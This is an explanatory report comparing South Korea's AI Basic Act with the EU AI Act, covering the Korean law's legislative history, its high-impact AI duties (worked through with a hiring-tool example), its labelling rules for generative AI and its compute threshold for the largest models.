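# South Korea's AI Basic Act and what it borrowed from the EU AI Act

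## The two laws and how one came to borrow from the other

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that has applied since 22 January 2026. It promotes the country's AI industry and places duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products built on it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is in charge of both promotion and regulation under the act. English titles vary because the Korean word *gibonbeop* can be translated as "basic act" or "framework act". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the second in its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

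Commentators usually compare the Korean law with the EU AI Act, a general law on AI that the European Union adopted about six months earlier. Both laws impose heavier duties on riskier uses, require disclosure of AI-generated content, and apply to foreign companies. The Korean law is much milder. It bans no uses of AI and caps fines at 30 million won (about US$20,000), while the largest EU fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

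### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems (Article 6) are legal, but their makers must meet detailed requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation and human oversight, before selling them. Limited-risk systems carry mostly transparency duties (Article 50), such as telling a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are minimal-risk, and the Act does not regulate them. General-purpose models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks, have no single use to classify, so the Act has separate rules for them.

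The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

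South Korea's duties on high-impact AI, its counterpart to the EU's high-risk tier, took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the similar European duties apply.

### From the 2021 bill to the 2026 law

South Korea's plan for an AI law predates the European draft. In December 2019, the government promised in its National AI Strategy to create a basic legal framework for AI within a year, on the principle of "allow first, regulate later". The fullest account of what followed is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) by Sangchul Park, a Seoul National University law professor who took part in the process.

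The European Commission published its proposal for the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. MSIT's leadership immediately asked experts for advice on it, and one of them, Park, advised against following it. On 1 July, 23 lawmakers led by Jeong Pil-mo introduced a bill to promote AI and create a "foundation for trust".

Others followed, and on 14 February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a text that merged seven bills. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park 2023, final version 2024) describes the merged bill's main regulatory category as "high-risk domain AI", or AI used in listed sensitive fields. Civil-society groups disliked the bill, above all for its allow-first principle. APC, an international network of such groups, objected that the bill offered no remedy to people harmed by AI. In July 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, called for closer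 alignment with the EU. In a press release of 24 August, it asked the National Assembly to delete the allow-first principle and introduce human rights impact assessments.

The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Park attributes this to the objections from activists and the commission. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, also mentions the uncertainty around the general election that April.

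The next Assembly started again with 19 bills (the Future of Privacy Forum counts 20). Its science and ICT committee merged them on 26 November 2024, and the Assembly dropped the allow-first principle during its review. On 17 December, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee conceded that parts of the text might be unfinished, but advised letting it depart "with the passenger doors open" and fixing it later by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, a few weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law. Despite the crisis, 260 of 264 lawmakers voted in favour, according to Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

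The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, with a year to prepare. In April a group of lawmakers tried to delay the regulatory duties by three years. The Human Rights Commission asked parliament to be careful, as MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reported, and the proposal failed to win support in committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) released a draft of the Enforcement Decree, which fills in the law's thresholds and procedures, on 17 September 2025. The final Decree came out on 21 January 2026, one day before businesses had to comply. By then the Assembly had amended the Act twice, in October 2025 and on 20 January 2026, as the official text from MSIT (2026) records.

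### "First" or "second"

Writers call the AI Basic Act both the world's first comprehensive AI law and its second, depending on what they count. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, Choi calls South Korea the second country with such a law, counting the EU's earlier law as the first. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* calls it the first nation to pass one, which depends on not counting the EU as a nation. Peru may also have passed one before South Korea, since Park counts its AI law of July 2023 among the general ones. The implementing rules for Peru's law happened to take effect on the same day as the Korean Act. Peru's law is by its title a law to promote the use of AI, so whether it came first depends on how much regulation "comprehensive" requires.

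Others judge which law came first by when it applied. Park describes the Korean regime as the first general AI law in full operation, and Asia News Network's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* makes a similar claim. This version is the most defensible, although the EU's bans and its rules for general-purpose models already applied, and MSIT has said it will impose no fines for at least the first year. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a claim about design instead, saying South Korea was first to put strategy, promotion and regulation into a single AI law.

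### A test for borrowing

A legal transplant is a rule that one legal system takes from another. The legal historian Alan Watson made the term standard with *Legal Transplants* (1974), where he argued that law changes mainly through borrowing, even between societies with little in common.

The Brussels effect is a more specific idea, which the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford set out in a 2012 article and then in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In its de facto form, companies adapt to EU rules to sell in Europe, then follow the same rules everywhere because doing so is cheaper, so the rules spread without any foreign government acting. In its de jure form, foreign governments adopt EU-style rules themselves. Bradford's 2012 article tied the second form to the first by arguing that exporters that already comply lobby at home for the same rules, so that their local competitors bear the same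 costs. The book also allows for governments that copy the EU for other reasons, a difference that matters for South Korea.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, since legislatures regulating the same technology at the same time will write similar clauses. To show that one law borrowed from another, we need closely matching wording, some sign that the drafters consulted the earlier law, and no shared source that more likely explains the match.

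Choi notes that South Korea's definition of an AI system resembles both the EU's and the OECD's. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation to which South Korea belongs, wrote its definition in 2019 and revised it in 2023.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works towards | a given set of human-defined objectives | explicit or implicit objectives | explicit or implicit objectives | a given goal |
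| Produces | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Affects | real or virtual environments | physical or virtual environments | physical or virtual environments | real and virtual environments |
| "Infers" its outputs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions adaptiveness | no | yes | yes | yes |

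The wording is close to the EU's, and Choi writes that the Act's concepts drew on international discussions including the EU AI Act. So far this looks like borrowing from Brussels. But in the first three rows, where the Korean text departs from the EU's, it matches the OECD's 2019 version, and the remaining two features are in the OECD's 2023 version. A blend of two OECD texts explains the Korean clause better than a copy of the European one does. (Translation could distort small differences like these, though Choi and the Future of Privacy Forum translate the clause in nearly the same way.)

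Korean lawmakers also had access to the OECD text. In October 2024, Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights and two other civil-society groups printed the OECD's 2023 definition in full in their *Civil Society Opinion on the AI Bills*. They urged the Assembly to adopt a compatible definition, arguing that the EU and others already used the OECD's. Most of the bills then pending defined AI itself as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. The groups thought this far too broad because it would cover old-fashioned translation software. The final Act kept that definition of "AI" alongside an OECD-style definition of "AI system".

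South Korea seems to have taken the term "high-impact AI" from Canada and applied it to a category that its own bills had already defined along European lines. Of the eleven bills the civil-society groups reviewed at the end of October 2024, none of those with a category for dangerous AI called it "high-impact"; the usual name was still "high-risk domain AI". The new name appeared during the merger in November. Park traces it to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that regulated "high-impact systems" and died in January 2025, eleven days after the Korean vote. The EU AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities", but only for the most powerful general-purpose models, so Canada is the better match. However, Park provides no drafting record, and the evidence of consultation is an insider's word. Park's earlier article says Canada modelled its own bill on the EU's draft.

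### Emulation, then recalibration

These two cases concern single terms, but Park argues that Seoul first emulated the EU AI Act's whole design in a milder form and then, after the law passed, changed the Korean law's logic through the Decree and guidelines.

The evidence supports the first half of the claim. The Korean Act, like the EU's, is "horizontal", meaning that one set of duties covers many sectors, and it requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for a listed set of sensitive uses. The OECD's principles contain no comparable system of duties, so they cannot be the common source. MSIT had asked for advice on the EU proposal in 2021, and its guideline on high-impact AI lists the EU AI Act as one of three sources, along with a Korean standards body's guideline and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

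Park's explanation of why this happened is more open to dispute. MSIT's AI policy arm descends from the old telecommunications ministry, and a horizontal law gave it authority over a technology that every other ministry also wanted to regulate. Activists and progressive lawmakers wanted European-style safeguards. Putting promotion and regulation in one bill gave each camp something it wanted, and Park reports that officials hinted informally that accepting the regulatory part was necessary to get the promotional part. Some of this is testimony from an interested witness, as Park had opposed the EU model since 2021 and later sat on a division of the presidential AI council that criticised the Act.

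Seth Hays, managing director of the consultancy APAC GATES, took the opposite view in Andrews's January 2025 article. Hays argued that there was no Brussels effect because the Korean law addresses immediate domestic worries, whereas the EU over-regulates. Hays cited the labelling of AI-generated content, which South Korea wanted during a crackdown on sexually explicit deepfakes. This example fits the argument poorly because the EU AI Act also requires such labels. Domestic motives and lighter rules also don't rule out EU influence, since a government can copy a foreign model for domestic reasons or soften what it copies. Andrews sees some EU influence in the Korean law's risk classes, human oversight, record-keeping and transparency.

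Hays has a better case under Bradford's 2012 definition. Nothing in Park's history shows Korean exporters lobbying for European rules to burden their rivals. Korean platforms welcomed the measures to promote AI but worried about the regulation, and an association representing Microsoft, OpenAI and other American firms asked for clearer and narrower duties. The pressure for EU-style law came from activists and the Human Rights Commission. The Act is therefore a transplant and an example of the de jure effect in Bradford's broad sense, but without the exporter lobbying that originally defined that effect.

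The recalibration began after the vote, as the US government attacked European regulation and the EU started to simplify its own rules. MSIT chose to reinterpret the Act, most importantly on who counts as a "user". In Park's example, company A develops a hiring tool, B resells it, C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies for a job. Under the EU AI Act, A is the provider and C the deployer, and both have duties to protect D, the affected person. The Korean Act puts duties on developers and on "AI-using operators", and many readers took the second group to include companies like C. MSIT's guidelines limit the second group to those who supply AI products or services to others. Under that interpretation, A and B have the duties, and C is a "user" whom they must protect. The statute's only direct protection for D is an impact assessment, which businesses need merely "endeavor" to carry out.

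This spared many ordinary businesses. In Park's view, it also turned a safety law into something like telecoms consumer protection, in which a small reseller may owe duties to a large, well-advised client. The reading is less settled than the diagram suggests, because MSIT's guidelines also recommend considering affected persons and, as Park points out, the guidelines do not bind the courts.

The presidential AI council has told MSIT to seek an amendment that replaces "user" with "affected person" and divides duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Both changes would bring the Korean text closer to the EU's. MSIT has formed a task force for this, according to Park, who questions how much of the amendment will reach the final bill.

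## High-impact AI and the EU's high-risk AI

Most of the Korean Act's regulatory duties apply only to high-impact AI. Under Article 2(4), an AI system is high-impact if it operates in one of ten listed areas and could significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The table lists these areas alongside the closest EU categories. Most of the EU categories come from Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists sensitive uses. The others fall under a separate EU rule for AI in products that safety law already covers.

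| Korean area | Closest EU high-risk category |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Critical infrastructure |
| Production of drinking water | Critical infrastructure |
| Provision and use of healthcare | Essential services, in part |
| Medical devices | Products under EU safety law |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | None by name |
| Biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests | Biometrics; law enforcement |
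| Judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening | Employment; essential services |
| Main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems | Critical infrastructure (road traffic); products under EU safety law |
| Public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service | Essential services |
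| Assessment of pupils from kindergarten to secondary school | Education, including universities and vocational training |

The Korean word *chaeyong* means recruitment, so the table uses "hiring" where CSET's translation uses "employment". The list therefore does not clearly cover AI that manages people already in a job.

An eleventh item lets the government add to these ten areas through the Enforcement Decree. It had added none by 23 August 2026, when the compliance guide *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026) was last checked against the law. The European Commission has less freedom, because it can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas. Two of those eight, as the Future of Privacy Forum lists them, have no named Korean counterpart: migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Korean items on public decisions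 and personal rights may be broad enough to cover some of the same systems.

### The two-step test

On the day the Act took effect, MSIT published guidelines for deciding which AI systems are high-impact, and it revised them a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). A company first checks whether its system operates in a listed area, then whether the system could have a significant effect. Both conditions are in Article 2(4) of the Act, although Andrew Eichen, in a 2026 article for IAPP, presents the second as MSIT's addition. The guidelines add an explanation of what "significant" means.

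Under the September 2025 draft, companies were to weigh how essential the threatened right is and how much the AI raises the risk to it, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). They could also consider a system's benefits and whether society accepts it. Eichen reports that the final version has separate criteria for each sector. The criterion for a medical device is its class under the Digital Medical Products Act. For decisions about individuals, the criteria include whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm.

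In many sectors, though not all, human review also affects whether a system counts as high-impact. A system generally doesn't if someone with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision, but it probably does if that person merely approves whatever the AI suggests.

Article 33 requires companies to carry out this review before they offer the product. According to MSIT's guideline on operators' duties, a company that concludes by itself that its system is high-impact can start complying without asking MSIT. A company that is unsure can ask MSIT to decide. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported in November 2025 that the draft Decree gave MSIT 30 days to answer. Eichen describes the answer as administrative guidance that does not bind the courts, so even if MSIT tells a company that its product is not high-impact, a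 court could still rule that it is.

### Article 34 and who must do what

Article 34 gives businesses that supply high-impact AI, or products built on it, five main duties: to manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and document all of this. The Decree requires them to keep the records for five years. An explanation must cover the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible.

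The Decree also makes companies publish the main points of their risk management, explanation and user protection plans, at their premises or online. They can leave out trade secrets, but they must give the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system, as Shin & Kim's *Enforcement of the AI Basic Act and Its Implications* (2026) explains.

The statute gives these duties to developers and AI-using operators alike. MSIT's guideline divides the work according to which of them controls each stage:

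| Duty | Developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Finds and treats risks in design, data, training and testing; passes on the records | Finds and treats risks in actual use, drawing on incidents and complaints |
| Explanation | Documents how the system works and what data trained it | Explains results to users and tells them how to ask |
| User protection | Collects data lawfully, designs for safety, tests for attacks and errors | Tests in the real setting, takes complaints, plans for compensation |
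| Human supervision | Decides when people should step in and builds the means to stop the system | Keeps the power to pause the system and trains its users |
| Records | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |

The guideline is relaxed in places. Companies don't have to supervise the system around the clock, and small ones can assign the job to existing staff. Companies should explain the particular decision when a result materially affects someone's rights, but a general description of the system is enough for minor outputs. They need only "endeavor" to do many of the tasks. Article 34 of the Act lets MSIT issue a more detailed notice, but MSIT can only recommend that companies follow it.

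Article 27 of the Decree treats an AI-using operator as having taken any measures the developer has taken on risk management, explanation or user protection, provided the operator has not significantly changed the system. The operator remains responsible for supervision and record-keeping. Eichen thinks the operator must still build the developer's measures into its own plan and add whatever its particular use requires. That reading is stricter than the Decree's wording, and the guideline supports both. It describes the rule as an exemption meant to avoid duplicate regulation, but its FAQ says operators still need a risk plan, which may borrow from the developer's.

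An operator that makes a significant change becomes a developer, as does a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact product. A start-up that builds hiring software on someone else's language model would therefore have a developer's duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about the training data. The Decree allows operators to ask developers for the documents they need, but developers only have to try to cooperate.

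When the Decree was still a draft, CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, complained that the broad term "AI business operator" left companies unsure of their duties. It wanted a clear distinction between companies that build AI systems and companies that put them into services for end users. The guideline now makes much of that distinction, but companies cannot count on a court to follow it.

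### The EU's heavier load on providers

The EU AI Act places most obligations for high-risk AI on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer obligations under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

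Eichen warns that Korean AI-using operators must do more than deployers under comparable laws. But the two groups only partly overlap. MSIT usually counts a hospital or employer that buys a system for its own use as a "user", which has no duties under Article 34.

Before selling the system, the EU provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (also used on toys and electrical goods) and registers the system in an EU database. South Korea has no equivalent of the assessment or the mark (Mulrenan, 2026, *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*). This difference matters less for hiring tools, because both laws rely heavily on the provider's own judgment, but the EU provider must finish the check before the sale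 and formally take responsibility for it.

The gap on bias is probably more important. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against it. Korea's Article 34 mentions training data only as something to explain. MSIT's guideline compares the Korean duties with a checklist for trustworthy AI from a Korean standards body. It marks all 13 items in the checklist's sections on bias as unrelated to those duties. The items it marks as related include a procedure for alerting staff to discrimination.

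### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells an employer software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. At first, a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision.

In South Korea, the hiring tool meets the first part of the test for high-impact AI because hiring is on the list. It generally does not meet the second part if the recruiter really examines the files and can depart from the ranking. In that case, the seller has no Article 34 duties.

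In the EU the tool is high-risk. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI for recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare for a human assessment. The seller might argue that a ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their performance at work, and ranking job candidates is a clear case of it. (Software that only converts CVs to a common format might still qualify for the exception.)

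If the employer then sets the tool to automatically reject everyone below a certain score, the EU classification stays the same, although EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions of this kind. In South Korea, the tool very likely becomes high-impact, and the seller's duties begin.

MSIT's guideline contains a sample compliance file for such a product, a fictional system called AI-Career that screens CVs, analyses video interviews and makes the final hiring decision. The file scores each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, then adds the two scores. A risk that directly affects rejections gets a 5 for severity, so if it occurs every month (a 4 for likelihood), it reaches the top risk band of 9 or more. The system warns its operators when its confidence in a result falls below 0.80. If acceptance rates differ too much between groups, such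 as men and women, staff review all the results for the group concerned. The company checks for bias monthly, which is more than the guideline's checklist comparison suggests is required.

Under the sample's user guide, customers may not reject anyone solely because of the AI's output, yet the product itself makes the final decision.

The Korean test is also hard to apply in this example, because the seller has to classify the tool before supplying it and the classification depends partly on how carefully the customer's recruiters will read the files. The EU classification depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider sells the system, which the provider knows.

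Applicants' rights also differ between South Korea and the EU. The Korean seller must give its explanations to the employer, as the user. MSIT acknowledges in its guideline that its advice to consider people like the applicant goes beyond the Act's legal meaning. A rejected applicant has a better claim under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. Since 15 March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation, according to a 2024 note by the law firm Yoon & Yang. These rights don't apply in the first version of the example, where a person decides. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle applicants to an explanation from the employer in both versions, once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

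### Impact assessments

Under Article 35, a business that offers high-impact AI must "endeavor" to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. This is a weaker version of what the Human Rights Commission requested in 2023. The same article gives companies a commercial reason to do the assessment. According to MSIT's impact assessment guideline, public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to assessed products.

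The company identifies the affected groups, such as job seekers or patients, and the rights at stake. It then judges how serious the effects could be and plans how to reduce them. According to Eichen, a company that has already done an EU assessment can reuse the paperwork.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment mandatory for some deployers of high-risk AI, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must assess the system before first using it and send the results to the supervising authority. An ordinary private employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool does not have to do this assessment.

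So neither law would require an assessment of the tool in the example if a private company bought it. If a ministry bought it, the EU law would require the ministry to assess its own use. In South Korea, the seller would have an incentive to assess the product, but only if it counted as high-impact. The European approach seems better suited to finding harms that depend on the setting, because the ministry knows who is applying and what happens to them.

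### Vagueness and flexibility

*Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era* (Bang, 2026) compares the two laws and argues that the term "high-impact" sounds neutral but is too ambiguous to give companies legal certainty. Bang also warns of a "liability lightning rod", in which responsibility moves from the businesses that supply AI to the front-line workers who use it, and proposes conditions that human involvement should meet before the law takes it into account.

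In the hiring example, adding a recruiter to the process takes the tool out of the high-impact category and relieves its seller of the Article 34 duties. The recruiter is left as the official decision-maker, perhaps with hundreds of files to read and no explanation of the ranking, and becomes easier to blame. An individual could also be blamed when the tool is high-impact, because the Decree requires the company to publish the name of the person supervising it. These rules don't settle who would pay damages.

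Bang's remedies are less convincing than the diagnosis. The draft submitted for review proposed fixing seven sectors, including medicine, finance and employment, and requiring 60 days' notice to a parliamentary committee before any change to the Decree. A journal reviewer objected that the draft did not justify the choice of sectors or the time limits.

Defenders of the Act consider its light regulation deliberate. Junho Lee, a partner at Bae, Kim & Lee, told Mulrenan that it was meant to help the industry grow, and only six of the Act's 43 articles impose duties on businesses. Separate criteria for each sector also make sense, since a loan decision and a nuclear plant endanger people in different ways. There is also a good argument for considering human review when classifying systems, because doing so encourages companies to keep people involved. A European seller of ranking software, by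 contrast, stays in the high-risk category however carefully its customers check the results.

That argument works only if the human review is genuine, and the Korean system has few ways to check. The seller makes the initial judgment, and MSIT sees it only if the seller asks for confirmation or MSIT investigates. Vague criteria can also make companies too cautious. Alex Roberts of the law firm Linklaters expects some to comply with more than they need to, or to hold back AI products, until the details are clearer. ITIF had objected in 2025 that the high-impact designation would create paperwork without making companies more accountable. The human review rule seems to be the bigger weakness, because it could exempt a product based on a review that nobody checks.

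Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers have proposed extending the list to AI that significantly influences decisions about workers' job placement, task allocation and personnel management. Their bill was one of nine proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026 to amend the Act, according to An Se-jun's article for the news site iNews24, *From Managing High-Risk AI to Relaxing Output Labels* (2026). Annex III of the EU AI Act already covers most of these uses, including promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. The bill would bring the two lists closer together, but on its own it would do little to regulate employers, because MSIT's reading of "user" would leave the new duties with the software's supplier.

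## Duties on generative AI, the largest models and foreign companies

A company can have duties under the AI Basic Act even if it supplies nothing in the ten high-impact areas. Article 31 covers generative AI, Article 32 the largest models and Article 36 foreign companies. For now, Article 31 probably affects far more businesses than the high-impact rules do. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that, when the Act took effect, the government said no service in South Korea yet counted as high-impact.

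### Notices and labels

Article 31 contains three separate duties.

| Duty | What it covers | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Products and services that use generative or high-impact AI | A statement in the contract, manual or terms of use, on the packaging or screen, or at the premises |
| Marking of output | Anything that generative AI produces | A label people can perceive, or a machine-readable mark plus one notice that people can perceive |
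| Disclosure of realistic fakes | Sound, images and video that are hard to tell from the real thing | Only a label that people can clearly recognise |

According to Eichen, MSIT's guidelines place all three duties on the AI-using operator, the business that supplies the product or service to users. A company that only licenses its model to other businesses has none of these duties, but if it also runs its own chatbot, it has them for the chatbot.

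Machine-readable marks include watermarks and metadata, the hidden information stored in a file. An extra notice must accompany these marks because the chair of the Assembly's science and ICT committee told MSIT to require one. Park sees no good reason for the notice, since people who use an image generator already know they are using AI.

The guidelines also distinguish between output that stays inside a service and output that leaves it. Inside a chatbot, a logo or a line such as "Meet Gemini, Google's AI assistant" is enough. Once users can download or share the output, the file itself needs a mark. For a text document, this can be a sentence at the beginning or an entry in the metadata. The distinction makes sense because people who receive AI output later are the most likely to mistake it for something else. The statute, however, only mentions informing users.

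Realistic fakes need stronger labels. A video must show a logo throughout, and operators must consider their users' age and physical condition. Artistic works can carry a less intrusive label. A realistic AI-generated image falls under both the second and third duties, an overlap that Park attributes to a drafting error.

According to Shin & Kim, operators are exempt when the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name or on-screen text. They are also exempt when they use the AI only for internal work, and MSIT can add exemptions. Private individuals who make things with generative AI have no duties under Article 31.

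### How the EU divides the same work

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives different duties to the company that makes a system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer). Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, sound, images and video. Deployers must disclose deepfakes they publish, and must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules have applied since August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems a few extra months to add the marks.

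Suppose an advertising agency uses an online video generator to create a realistic doctor who recommends a vitamin pill. In South Korea, the company running the generator must put a visible logo on the video. The agency has no duty under Article 31, because MSIT's guidelines exclude businesses that merely supply things they have made with AI. If it crops out the logo, it doesn't have to add another under that article. In the EU, the generator's provider must embed a hidden mark in the video, and the agency must tell viewers that the doctor is fake.

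The EU's division seems better here, because the agency decides where the advertisement appears and what viewers see. The Korean rule ensures the video has a visible label when it leaves the generator, even if the agency is dishonest. But as Park points out, cropping an image or trimming a clip can remove such a label. Park also notes that end users, whom the Act doesn't regulate, make most deepfakes. The EU's deployer duties have a similar gap, since they exclude personal, non-professional use.

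The laws also differ on who receives the advance notice. In the hiring example, the Korean seller of a high-impact tool must tell the employer, who presumably already knows it uses AI. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require the employer to tell the applicants, once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

ITIF wanted the Assembly to remove the labelling duties. It argued that people can easily strip out marks, and that Koreans who get used to labels may trust unlabelled fakes on foreign sites. It preferred voluntary standards for recording where content comes from, and laws against specific harms such as election disinformation. The same objection applies to the EU's rules. It is a good reason not to rely on labels against determined fraudsters, but labels can still help when people share content without meaning to deceive anyone.

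An Se-jun reported that two bills from July 2026 would change the Korean rules. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and that companies offering services built on the developers' AI add labels people can recognise. The duty on developers matches the EU's Article 50, but the EU makes whoever publishes the fake responsible for the visible disclosure. Under Ahn's bill, the advertising agency would still have no duty unless MSIT also changed its interpretation of who counts as an operator.

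Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers proposed an exemption for simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Article 50 of the EU AI Act already exempts providers from marking output when the AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. Colour correction would easily qualify, but a new background might not, since it can change where a photograph appears to have been taken.

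### High-performance AI

The Act's safety duties for the largest models apply only to systems that meet all three conditions in Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree:

- Training the system took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in total.
- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

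A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Eichen and an English version of MSIT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), both give the threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second". This is a mistake, because the Decree counts the total operations used in training, while operations per second measure a computer's speed. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

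The duties fall on the developer that trained the system. Under MSIT's guidelines, the developer must look for errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. It must update its findings every quarter. Risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, and must repeat the assessment after the developer tries to reduce a risk.

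The developer also needs a team to handle safety incidents, which include loss of control over the system, leaks of personal data and harmful output. The developer must report an incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning about it, submit an initial report on its response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days.

Separately, the company must file documents on its safety measures within three months of determining that the system meets the three conditions. It must file again within one month of discovering new risks or changing the system in a way that increases risk. The law firm Baker Botts found similar filing deadlines in MSIT's draft safety notice.

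According to Eichen, these duties, like a developer's high-impact duties, can pass to another company that substantially modifies the system, for instance by building it into high-impact AI.

The EU AI Act has comparable duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models with similar capabilities or reach. In South Korea, a model must exceed the compute threshold and meet the other two conditions, so a smaller model cannot qualify however dangerous it is.

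The EU's safety duties for frontier AI had applied since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect three weeks before the Korean law. Korean officials nevertheless described their own duties as the first in any country's law, Jie reported.

### An American number

In its press release, MSIT explains the choice of 10²⁶ by referring to foreign regulatory trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". It also lists the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶, so it knew about both figures and chose the American one. The evidence of borrowing is stronger here than for most of the Act because the ministry itself named the foreign rule.

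The same number had appeared in Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, which required developers to report on models above that threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). MSIT's November 2025 release doesn't mention the order. The only American law it names is California's, which took effect in January 2026. The order may have influenced South Korea indirectly, through California.

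Park traces Article 32 to the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. This part of the Korean law therefore seems to draw mainly on international and American models.

### Does any model qualify?

In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad had reached 10²⁶ operations, though the government expected some to do so soon. In January 2026, the government still believed no existing model met the criteria, according to Jie.

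Park cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that suggest two models did meet the first condition. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If these estimates are roughly right, the government must have either used different figures or thought that the models failed one of the other conditions. It would be hard to argue that Grok 4 did not use state-of-the-art technology. Neither Park nor Eichen names a model that MSIT has held to qualify, but the government's January statement is a poor guide to the larger models that companies have released since.

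ITIF objects to any threshold based on training computation. It argues that the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do or how people will use it, that a little extra training can make a small model much more dangerous, and that better chips and algorithms soon make any threshold outdated. Park adds that models now gain much of their ability from computation they perform while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. The Decree's two extra conditions partly address the worry about burdening harmless large models, but they don't bring dangerous small models under the rules.

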